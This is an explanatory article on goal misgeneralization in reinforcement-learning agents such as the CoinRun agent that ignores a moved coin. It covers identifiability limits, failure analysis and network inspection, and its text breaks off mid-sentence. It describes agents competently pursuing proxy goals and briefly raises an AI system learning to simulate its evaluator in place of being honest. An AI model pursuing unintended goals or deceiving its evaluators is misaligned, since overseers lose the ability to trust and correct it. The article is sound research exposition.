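# How goal misgeneralization was uncovered in CoinRun and gridworld agents

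## The games, the agents and two ways to fail

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The first demonstrations came in 2021, from agents that play simple video games. The best-known agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from a coin at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, although the reward had been correct all along. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) is the main account of these experiments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added cases, two of them in gridworlds, which are small games on a board of squares.

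### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (in CoinRun, a small colour picture of the game) and picks an action, such as jumping or moving right. The game then advances one step and gives back a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. One playthrough is an episode, and the total reward from an episode is its return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

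Researchers usually discount rewards that come late. With a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, a reward $r_t$ that arrives at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t r_t$, and the return is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. CoinRun's designers set $\gamma$ to 0.999 and estimated that a perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A coin worth 10 points therefore counts for about 9.5 on the quickest levels and about 6.1 on the slowest, so an agent gains a little by finishing sooner.

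Each agent in the CoinRun experiments is a neural network with two outputs, an actor that chooses the next action and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, if an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. When the trained agent plays, only the actor chooses the moves, so the agent can take actions that lead to low estimates from the critic.

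### CoinRun and its level generator

CoinRun is a much simpler imitation of platform games like *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The player's character starts at the far left and must get past chasms, stationary saws and pacing enemies, all of them deadly, to reach the coin. The view follows the character as it moves. Only the coin earns a reward, so the player gets no points for distance, survival or touching the wall at the end. The episode ends when the character takes the coin or dies, and in the original game also after 1,000 steps. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin gives a reward of 10 and is always beside the wall at the right-hand end.

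Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun to measure a different problem, overfitting, in which an agent memorises its practice levels and learns little that carries over to others (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Most benchmarks of the time could not reveal overfitting, because researchers trained and tested their agents on the same levels. Measuring it takes more levels than anyone would draw by hand, so CoinRun uses procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a number called a seed.

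An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels solved 99 percent of those levels but only 67 percent of new ones. An agent of the same design with an unlimited supply of levels solved 98 percent of both its training levels and new ones. According to *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's announcement of the game, an agent with the unlimited supply sees roughly two million levels once each, so memorising them would not help it.

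But a generator only keeps an agent from memorising the things it varies. The 2018 program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which governs the number of sections in a level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) added a revised CoinRun to Procgen, a suite of 16 such games, and Langosco and colleagues adapted that version. The revised program varies the platforms, crates, obstacles and artwork but always puts the coin at the far right. Since the designers drew practice and test levels from the same generator, an agent could pass their test of generalization without seeing a coin anywhere else.

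### Goals, and levels that tell them apart

The intended goal is what the agent is rewarded for, which in CoinRun is collecting the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns high reward in training because it is correlated with the intended one. Reaching the right-hand end of the level is a proxy goal in CoinRun, since an agent that gets there during training also gets the coin.

Training levels come from the same generator, with the same settings, as the levels the agent learned on, and they include levels it has never seen. A shifted level differs in something that training held fixed, such as the coin's position. In a distinguishing level, pursuing the intended goal leads to different behaviour from pursuing the proxy goal.

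Moving the coin does not always show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the wall. If the coin is on the floor of the only passage to the right, an agent running for the wall picks it up anyway. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent that cannot see the coin would still touch it by accident. Without this invisible-coin baseline, a count of collected coins is hard to interpret.

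Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the distinction a mathematical form. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the same quantity under the proxy goal $\tilde R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal:

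$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is distinguishing by a margin $C$ if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a return more than $C$ below the maximum under the intended goal. Suppose the coin lies on a high ledge that a good player can reach in 100 steps. Under the intended goal, getting the coin is worth about 9 points after discounting, while the fastest run to the wall passes under the ledge and earns nothing. The level is then distinguishing for any $C$ below about 9.

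The definition considers only whether pursuing the proxy goal reduces the intended reward, not whether pursuing the intended goal reduces the proxy reward. The first matters because a loss of intended reward could steer training away from the proxy goal. In a non-distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses no intended reward, so training on that level does not discourage the proxy goal.

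### Two failures with the same score

Two agents can play the level with the ledge very differently and both get a return of zero. If there is a saw near the start, one agent might walk into it and die. The other might jump over the saw, run under the ledge, clear every chasm and enemy after it, and reach the right-hand wall.

Dying at the saw is a capability failure because the agent no longer acts competently in changed conditions. Getting stuck against a crate is another. Running to the wall is goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps all its skill at the game but uses it to pursue the proxy goal. Real capability failures are easy to produce. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues give a CoinRun example that they made by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

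The two failures are easy to tell apart by eye in CoinRun, but a general definition needs a way to decide whether behaviour is directed at a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of states and actions in an episode. The first is that something pursuing a reward function produced it, which gives the trajectory a probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, averaged over many candidate reward functions. The second is that a fixed rule with no goal produced it, which gives a probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averaged over many such rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average.

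They checked this in a gridworld small enough that they could list every possible goal square. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directed behaviour for a policy that walked to the square where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random once it was off that route. This calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger games, so in CoinRun they counted outcomes instead. They classed an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and an agent that missed the coin and reached the end as goal misgeneralization.

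Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough for it to do the task well. This excludes an agent that runs past the coin only because it never learned the jump needed to reach it. They call their account of capability provisional. Capability is also the harder half of the definition to check, because watching an agent ignore a coin does not show whether it could have fetched it.

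Both groups argue that competent failures are more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues write that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. Shah and colleagues show the difference in the scores of an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a three-dimensional world. In training, a partner bot, when present, demonstrates the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. CoinRun has no penalties, so the two kinds of failure score the same there, and the claim of greater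 danger depends on settings where an agent can do worse than it would by doing nothing.

Competence may also make the failure harder to notice. Unlike an agent that dies on a saw, one that dodges every hazard and finishes at the far wall looks much like an agent that is playing well. To notice the failure, a viewer has to know that the goal was to get the coin and watch for whether the agent does.

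### Where the experiments and the name came from

The distinction predates the experiments. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, separated "benign" from "malign" failures in 2018, defining malign failures as those in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal. Mikulik (2019) proposed in *2-D Robustness* that the robustness of capabilities and of goals be treated as separate scales. At that time, nobody had shown a trained agent failing in the malign way.

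That was the aim of a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme where new collaborators work on short research projects. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* lists Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau as the members, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. Lee Sharkey, from another team at the camp, suggested using Procgen and came up with the CoinRun demonstration. The group presented early results in 2021, and the full paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022.

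*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the early version by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, called the effect an "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah, the DeepMind researcher who led the other 2022 paper, proposed "goal misgeneralization", and the team adopted it, partly to prevent confusion with reward misspecification. In reward misspecification, the designers reward the wrong thing, and the agent scores well while doing something they did not want. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, by contrast, scores badly on the reward that trained it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the newer name for an agent that "performs competently but pursues unintended goals" on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

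The word "goal" can suggest more than the experiments show. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes the possibility of mesa-optimization, in which training produces a network that itself searches through possible actions or plans and picks those that score highest on an objective stored inside it. Whether a system does this depends on its internal workings and can't be determined from its behaviour alone. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably without doing any search. It uses a separate term, the behavioural objective, for whatever a system's behaviour appears to be optimizing.

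The CoinRun result concerns the behavioural objective, so saying that an agent pursues the end of the level only describes and predicts where it goes. The agent could reach the right-hand wall by planning a route or by following reflexes such as "run right, and jump at gaps", and the two might look identical on screen. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and Shah and colleagues likewise do not require an internal representation of a goal.

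The trained network already determined how the CoinRun agent would behave when the coin was moved, before anyone tested it. The same was true of an agent in a related game that kept gathering keys after it had enough to open every chest. The people who trained these agents had the level generator before training, the returns during it and the complete network afterwards, and they could watch the agent play at any time. What could each observer have known about the wrong goal from this information, and when?

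## Why behaviour in training could not separate the two goals

An observer could not have told whether the CoinRun agent was trying to reach the coin or the end of the level, however many training episodes they watched, because both goals required the same actions on every training level.

### Two goals, one best policy

Suppose the intended goal gives 10 points for touching the coin, and the proxy goal gives 10 points for reaching the spot beside the end wall. The coin is always on that spot in training levels, so an agent that gets one reward also gets the other, at the same step and with the same discount. If a saw ends the run, the agent gets neither. Any given policy therefore gets the same return under both goals on every training level, so the same policies are best for both.

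Bayes' rule shows what this means for an observer. After $n$ training episodes with trajectories $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$, the odds that the agent is pursuing the coin rather than the end are

$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)}{P(\text{end}\mid\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)}=\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(\tau_i\mid\text{coin})}{p(\tau_i\mid\text{end})}.$$

To use the formula, the observer needs a rule for how probable a goal makes a given trajectory. A popular choice, which Langosco and colleagues mention, makes the probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, where $R(\tau)$ is the reward that the trajectory earns. This describes an agent that usually does well but sometimes makes mistakes. Both goals give every training trajectory the same reward, even when the agent falls into a chasm, so each fraction in the product equals 1. An observer who starts with even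 odds therefore still has even odds after two million levels.

The training algorithm can't separate the two goals either, because it changes the network only in response to reward. Shah and colleagues explain that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well in training and then produce different behaviour in a test. Which one training finds depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting parameters, and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to find some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues conclude that misgeneralization is unavoidable in their CoinRun and maze games unless those biases happen to match what the designers intended.

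There are more than two candidate goals. "Reach the end" could mean "keep moving right" or "go to the tall wall that faces left", and ordinary levels don't separate these goals from each other or from getting the coin.

### What an experimenter can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to work backwards from an agent's behaviour to the reward it is pursuing. Its basic difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the condition for a fit in 2000. Let the vector $R$ give the reward for each state, let the matrix $P_\pi$ give the chances of moving between states under the observed policy $\pi$, and let $P_a$ give the same chances when the agent always takes action $a$. Then $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

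$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0.$$

The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the agent's expected return from each state if it follows its policy. The inequality requires that taking any other action for one step never increases the return the agent can expect afterwards. Many different vectors $R$ usually satisfy this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every action then yields the same return.

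In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separated the harmless part of this ambiguity, which they call representational unidentifiability, from the part that matters. It arises because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, never changes what an agent should do in any environment. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states create the same incentives. Amin and Singh also put the all-zero reward in this category. No experiment can remove this kind of ambiguity.

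Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity between two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the observer is watching. Whether the CoinRun agent is pursuing the coin or the wall is an example. Whether the coin is worth 10 points or 1 is a representational ambiguity instead, because the optimal behaviour would be the same in every environment.

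Amin and Singh illustrate the problem with an agent in a small walled grid that always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. Its moves could mean that only $x$ carries a reward, or that another square, $y$, carries a smaller one and the agent passes through $y$ whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. When the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's new route shows that $y$ also carries a reward. A further rearrangement shows that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, which gives some information about the size of each reward.

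The example also shows that an observer can sometimes learn about an agent's goal from a level that doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Suppose two equally short routes lead to $x$ and only one passes through $y$. An agent rewarded only for $x$ earns the same reward on either route, so training does not correct an agent that always goes through $y$, but that steady preference gives an observer a clue to its goal. CoinRun's training levels don't provide even this clue, because every policy earns the same return whether the reward is for reaching the coin or the wall.

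How much can experiments recover? Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter with unlimited power over the environment, who can decide where every action leads from every state. The method has two stages:

1. The experimenter offers the agent direct choices between pairs of states. In state $s$, one action stays put and another leads to $s'$, where the agent has the same choice in reverse. If the agent stays in $s$, then $s$ is worth at least as much as $s'$. One experiment can test half as many pairs as there are states, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst.
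2. In every remaining state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. Adjusting $\alpha$ up or down after each answer closes in on the point where the agent is indifferent, and that point gives the value of the state on a scale from worst to best.

With $d$ states and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the number of experiments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. With 1,000 states, it would take about ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven more to place all the others to within a hundredth. The experimenter then knows the reward as fully as behaviour can reveal it, apart from the choice of units. The exception is an agent with the same reward in every state, because its choices reveal nothing about that reward.

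Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also tried a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square carried a reward of 10 and five carried a reward of 1. From a single maze, even the best combination of maze and estimation method misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 points on average. For experimenters who can show several mazes, they propose choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, assuming the agent gives the least helpful response. They prove that this rule needs more experiments than the best possible strategy by only a logarithmic factor.

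Separating the two goals requires moving the coin. The coin's position is part of the state of a CoinRun game, and training only visits states in which the coin is beside the wall. The agent's behaviour in those states puts no limit on how it might value a coin on a ledge. If one branch of a fork ends at the coin and the other at a bare wall, the agent faces the kind of direct choice that the first stage of the method relies on. Someone who has the trained network can also test it without running the game, by feeding it a single image and seeing which action it picks, but the image still has to show the coin somewhere new.

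Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh's distinction and say that goal misgeneralization can arise when an agent first meets the situations that distinguish the two goals during the test. The distinction only partly applies, though, because inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment the experimenter shows it, and a trained network may not. Under that assumption, an agent stuck against a crate in an unfamiliar level would appear to value the crate. Moving the coin is informative only if the agent can still play the game afterwards, which is why the CoinRun experiments had to count capability failures separately. The method also assumes that one fixed reward explains all the agent's choices. A network trained on CoinRun may not have one, and it might run for the coin in some levels and for the wall in others.

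### Which actions past behaviour can rule out

An observer who can't run experiments might try only to rule out some of the things the agent could do in a new situation, rather than identify its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out when that is possible. They treat the agent as if it acts on a world model, a set of variables that each depend on some of the others and on hidden random factors. One variable is the agent's decision and another is its utility $Y$, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility under its model. They claim only that the model describes a network's behaviour, not that the network contains one.

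An agent is grounded in its training environment if its model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision there. Two agents grounded in the same environment can still make different choices in another. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects exactly. Doctors then give every patient a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a value that 40 percent of patients had in training. According to one model that fits all the training data, treatment 1 now succeeds 80 percent of the time and treatment 0 only 20 percent. According to another model that also fits all the data, treatment 1 succeeds 40 percent of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 80 percent. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

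In general, suppose somebody fixes a variable at the value $z$. The agent's preference gap between decisions $d$ and $d^*$ is the difference in expected utility according to its own model:

$$\Delta_{d>d^*}=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(z),d]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(z),d^*].$$

The notation $do(z)$ means that someone has set $z$ from outside, so its value reveals nothing about the hidden factors that normally determine it. The observer can rule out $d^*$ if some other decision does better under every model that fits the data. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains.

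Theorem 1 of the paper gives the exact condition. Write $c$ for whatever else the agent knows when it decides, and $P_d$ for the probabilities in training when the agent takes decision $d$. Each decision then has a chance $q_d=P_d(c,z)$ that $c$ and $z$ occur together, a chance $m_d=1-P_d(z)$ that the variable has some value other than $z$, and an average utility $y_d$ in the cases where $c$ and $z$ both hold. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions $d$ and $d^*$ for which

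$$\frac{q_d\,y_d}{q_d+m_d}-\frac{q_{d^*}\,y_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}>0.$$

The first fraction is the lowest utility $d$ could have under any model that fits the data, and the second is the highest $d^*$ could have.

For the coin, let $z$ be "the coin is on a ledge, away from the wall", let $d$ be "go to the ledge" and let $d^*$ be "run to the wall". Treat the whole run as one decision and leave out any further context $c$. Then $q_d$ is just $P_d(z)$, so both denominators equal 1. The generator places the coin before the agent moves, so $z$ has the same probability $p$ whatever the agent does. If $u$ and $v$ are the average utilities of going to the ledge and running to the wall in training levels with the coin on the ledge, the left-hand side becomes

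$$pu-(pv+1-p)=p(1+u-v)-1.$$

In the original training levels the coin was never on a ledge, so $p=0$ and the result is $0-1=-1$. That is the lowest value a gap between two utilities can take, so the observer can't rule out either action. (The theorem strictly requires every combination of values to have some chance of appearing in training, so this is the limit as $p$ shrinks to zero.)

Suppose the coin is on a ledge in a share $p$ of training levels, and in those levels going to the ledge always succeeds while running to the wall always fails. Then $u=1$, $v=0$ and the left-hand side is $2p-1$. The observer can rule out a run to the wall only if the coin is on a ledge in more than half of the training levels. With a smaller advantage, such as $u=0.9$ and $v=0.4$, the share has to exceed two thirds. For the medical example, where $p=0.4$, $u=1$ and $v=0.5$, the same formula gives $-0.4$,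 which matches the paper's figure.

The threshold of one half comes from a worst case. In the share $p$ of levels where the coin was on a ledge anyway, a grounded model has to match what happened. In the rest, it could predict that going to a ledge would have failed and running to the wall would have succeeded. That would be reasonable only if some hidden factor affected both where the coin appears and which action succeeds. The theorem allows for such hidden common causes, but a generator that places coins at random gives no reason to suspect one. If the observer can exclude them, grounding fixes the preference gap at $u-v$ for any $p$ above zero, however small. The result at $p=0$ doesn't depend on the worst case, because there are then no levels from which to learn $u$ or $v$. Training can also improve behaviour at shares well below one half. When Langosco and colleagues randomized the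 coin's position in just 2 percent of levels, agents became much better at pursuing it.

The theorem is only an analogy for the CoinRun result, because it takes the agent's utility as known and its beliefs as uncertain, while goal misgeneralization concerns an uncertain goal. Still, a mistaken belief can produce the same behaviour as a mistaken goal. An agent could aim for the reward and predict every training level correctly, but believe that the reward comes from reaching the wall. It would run past a coin on a ledge, just as an agent with the proxy goal would. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has adopted a proxy for the utility the observer measures. If nothing is known about how the two are related, the observer can rule out nothing. If the proxy agrees with at least a share $\alpha$ of the measured successes, the preference gap has a lower bound of $\alpha P_d(z,Y=1)-1$.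 In CoinRun, coin and wall agree perfectly in training, so $\alpha=1$. But $P_d(z,Y=1)$ is zero when the coin is never on a ledge, so the bound is again $-1$.

The theorem also requires the observer to specify what will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that some variable will behave differently, and not how, no amount of past behaviour lets the observer rule out any decision. An observer of CoinRun who knew only that the test levels would differ somehow could therefore not have used the agent's behaviour in training to rule out anything it might do in them.

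### Proxies that sometimes fail in training

All of this depends on the proxy matching the intended goal throughout training, as reaching the end wall did in CoinRun. Many proxies match it only most of the time. When the two goals require different actions, the agent's choice is evidence of which one it is pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues present their keys-and-chests game as a case of this kind. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. Since chests outnumber keys in training, an agent that focuses on collecting keys and opens chests along the way does well. But an agent that only collected keys would score nothing, so the two goals are not equivalent even in training. An agent that already holds a key, with a chest close by and another key far away, should usually open the chest first because later rewards are discounted. If it regularly went for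 the key instead, an observer could notice without changing the game.

In Monster Gridworld, a game from Shah and colleagues, the agent gets a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no points. In 25-step episodes, monsters are almost always around, so collecting shields is usually sensible. The possible goals range from preferring shields only while there are monsters to always preferring them. Shah and colleagues point out that training does contain the information needed to tell these goals apart, because the agent eats some apples and is never rewarded for a shield. But an agent that always prefers shields still scores well in such short episodes, which is enough for the wrong goal to survive. An observer could tell the goals apart most easily in the rare moments when the monsters are gone before the episode ends.

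Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove how rare distinguishing levels must be for a wrong goal to survive in this way. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ now stands for the share of training levels that are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, it can therefore stop at this agent when $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. The proof shows only that this can happen, but in their experiments it often did. They trained agents in three gridworlds with shares from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. In two of the games, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing, while in the third, 1 percent was enough to prevent it. Langosco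 and colleagues likewise found that a maze agent kept targeting the top right corner after they began placing the cheese at random within a small region there.

Even when distinguishing levels are too rare to correct the agent, an observer may still see it pursue the wrong goal. If 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. In the mouse-and-cheese maze from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where 1 percent was too little for standard training, someone watching that many levels could well have seen the mouse head for the corner while the cheese lay elsewhere. They would have to look for this behaviour, because the average return would fall by at most one hundredth of its possible range, and the drop wouldn't show that the mouse was missing the cheese.

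When the proxy is perfect, the training episodes are equally likely under both goals, so they cancel out in Bayes' rule and leave the starting odds $P(\text{coin})/P(\text{end})$ unchanged. Those odds need not be even, and knowledge of how networks learn can inform them. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn proxies that rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or that give more frequent feedback. Moving right may be easier for a network to learn than recognising a coin and steering towards it, but it would take experiments on many agents to show whether such biases are regular enough to support a prediction. Someone who judged the wall four times as likely as the coin before training would have favoured the right answer, but their odds would still have been four to one after watching every training level.

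## What scores, failures and network inspection showed on training levels

Before anyone moved the coin, researchers could do more than watch recordings of play. They could also measure how often an agent finished levels it had never seen, sort its failures by cause and examine the trained network. Jacob Hilton and colleagues did all three with one CoinRun agent and published their findings and the network in 2020. They were studying how a network detects the objects in a game and uses them, not which goal it pursues. Their work is still a good record of what a careful observer could learn from ordinary levels, because the AI Safety Camp team later ran the same network on levels with a moved coin.

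The agent chose each action from a single 64×64-pixel image of the game and had no memory of earlier images. It trained for about two billion time steps on the original version of CoinRun, which shows how fast the character is moving with two small squares in a corner of the image. Its critic in effect estimated the chance that the agent would finish the level, discounted for delay.

### Success on unseen levels

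The agent failed about 1 level in 200. Hilton and colleagues also trained pairs of agents on fixed sets of levels and tested each agent on 10,000 levels outside its set. The two agents trained on 100 levels finished 62 and 64 percent of the unseen levels, while the two trained on 100,000 levels finished 99.25 and 99.35 percent.

A sample of 10,000 levels is enough to estimate a success rate of that size on ordinary CoinRun to within about 0.2 percentage points. The agents trained on 100,000 levels did almost as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun for this comparison, which rules out memorisation as the explanation for a high score.

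But every unseen level still had its coin beside the wall, so an agent that runs for the wall would score the same as an equally skilled agent that runs for the coin. Testing on more of these levels would measure the agent's skill more precisely, but it wouldn't show which goal the agent was pursuing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their gridworld agents separately on 256 ordinary levels and 256 distinguishing levels. In their mouse-and-cheese maze, when 1 percent of training levels were distinguishing levels, standard training still produced a mouse that headed for the corner. Other methods, which repeatedly train on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, produced a mouse that went to the cheese. Both kinds of mouse scored high on the ordinary levels.

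In the same researchers' version of keys and chests, the only agents that scored poorly on ordinary levels were those trained exclusively on distinguishing levels. These agents had never practised with few keys and many chests. Scores on ordinary levels revealed that lack of practice but did not identify the agents that gathered far too many keys.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that retraining an agent with a different random seed can also change which goal it pursues on unfamiliar inputs without changing its test score. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for goals that training can't separate, and applies the idea to AI systems that learn from an evaluator's feedback. Even if the feedback is always correct during training, a system may learn to simulate the evaluator rather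 than to be honest. The difference could then appear on questions that training can't include because they are too hard for people to evaluate.

Langosco and colleagues write that preventing goal misgeneralization takes "diversity of a different sort" from the kind Procgen offers. CoinRun's designers, Cobbe and colleagues, had already varied the coins' positions in CoinRun-Platforms, a game they introduced alongside CoinRun in 2018. It scatters several coins at random across the platforms. The agent gets 1 point for each coin and another 9 for collecting them all, and it sometimes has to retrace its steps. An agent that only ran to the right would miss any coins off its path and score lower.

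The 2018 experiments also measured overfitting on CoinRun-Platforms, using agents that trained on it from the start and had a memory, which they needed for exploring. Their scores therefore could not show what an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun would do when the coin was somewhere else.

### Failures sorted by cause

An agent that almost always succeeds might still reveal its goal when it fails. Hilton and colleagues ran their agent on 10,000 levels and sorted its failures by the object it had hit. Saws caused it to fail 0.37 percent of levels, enemies moving left 0.16 percent, enemies moving right 0.12 percent, and other or multiple reasons 0.08 percent. These failures total 0.73 percent, a little higher than their rough figure of 1 in 200.

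Hilton and colleagues also went through several failures step by step. In one, an enemy passed in front of a saw and hid it. The agent drifted too far right in mid-air, and by the time the saw reappeared it was too late to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy. They traced many failures to the agent's lack of memory, because an agent that sees only the current picture can't allow for a saw that has just been hidden. Bad luck often contributed too, because each move is drawn at random from the probabilities the agent assigns to its possible actions.

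All of these are capability failures, and an ordinary level allows almost no other kind. The agent misses the coin only if it dies, gets stuck or runs out of time, and each of these also keeps it from reaching the wall. As long as the coin is at the end, none of the failures will be cases of goal misgeneralization, whatever the agent's goal.

Hilton and colleagues also looked for errors by searching for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic predicted. They found objects that the network had misidentified. The search could not have revealed a wrong goal on ordinary levels, because an agent heading for the wall always got the reward when it arrived, as the critic predicted.

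The team tested their understanding of the network by editing it to blind the agent to particular objects. If they had correctly identified the part that detects saws, disabling it should make the agent run into saws without affecting its other skills. The table gives the percentage of levels each version failed, by cause.

| Version | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or multiple |
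|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to miss saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits worked as intended, though not completely. The agent hit far fewer saws after the edit than when the saws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. (The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies in the third row is less odd than it looks, because enemies change direction.)

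The published edits blinded the agent to saws and enemies but not to the coin. Blinding it to the coin would have been informative and would not have required a new kind of level. If the edited agent had often stopped short of the coin or wandered near it, that would have been good evidence that the original agent used the coin to steer. If it had kept finishing levels, the result would have been harder to interpret. An agent that runs for the wall would still finish, but so might one that normally heads right until it sees a coin, since it could keep running and hit the unseen coin beside the wall. The agent might also finish because the edit was incomplete and it could still partly see the coin.

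### What the critic appeared to value

In the third of the network's five image-processing layers, Hilton and colleagues found 16 features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular things in the picture. They named each feature after the patches of game pictures that activated it most strongly. One feature responded to coins, and others responded to saws, the ends of platforms, and long left-facing walls like the one at the end of a level.

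The team then used attribution, a method that divides the critic's estimate among the features and the places in the picture where they are active. Coins usually raised the estimate, while saws and enemies usually lowered it. The estimate also jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step when the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

Training on more levels also made the networks easier to understand. Two researchers judged what percentage of each network's features consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the critic in a sensible way. Their ratings averaged 20 percent for networks trained on 100 levels and 84 percent for those trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues treated these ratings as illustrative, because the judgments were subjective and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on.

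A reader could reasonably have concluded that the agent had learned to recognise the coin and was playing to get it. The agent finished nearly every level, its mistakes had ordinary explanations, and seeing the coin raised its critic's estimate of future reward. Hilton and colleagues had not tested whether the agent would still go to the coin if it were moved, but their results gave little reason to doubt that it would.

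Most of the evidence about the coin came from the critic, which does not choose the moves, and this weakens that conclusion. In training, a coin on the screen meant that a reward was close, whatever the actor was heading for. An accurate critic would therefore raise its estimate of future reward when a coin appeared, even if the actor had learned only to run right.

Hilton and colleagues described another difficulty, which they suspected was behind some puzzling attributions. A coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every level, so the network can divide the credit between them in many ways. Suppose the critic's estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. Let $x_{\text{coin}}$ equal 1 when a coin is visible and 0 otherwise, and define $x_{\text{wall}}$ in the same way. The change in the estimate is then

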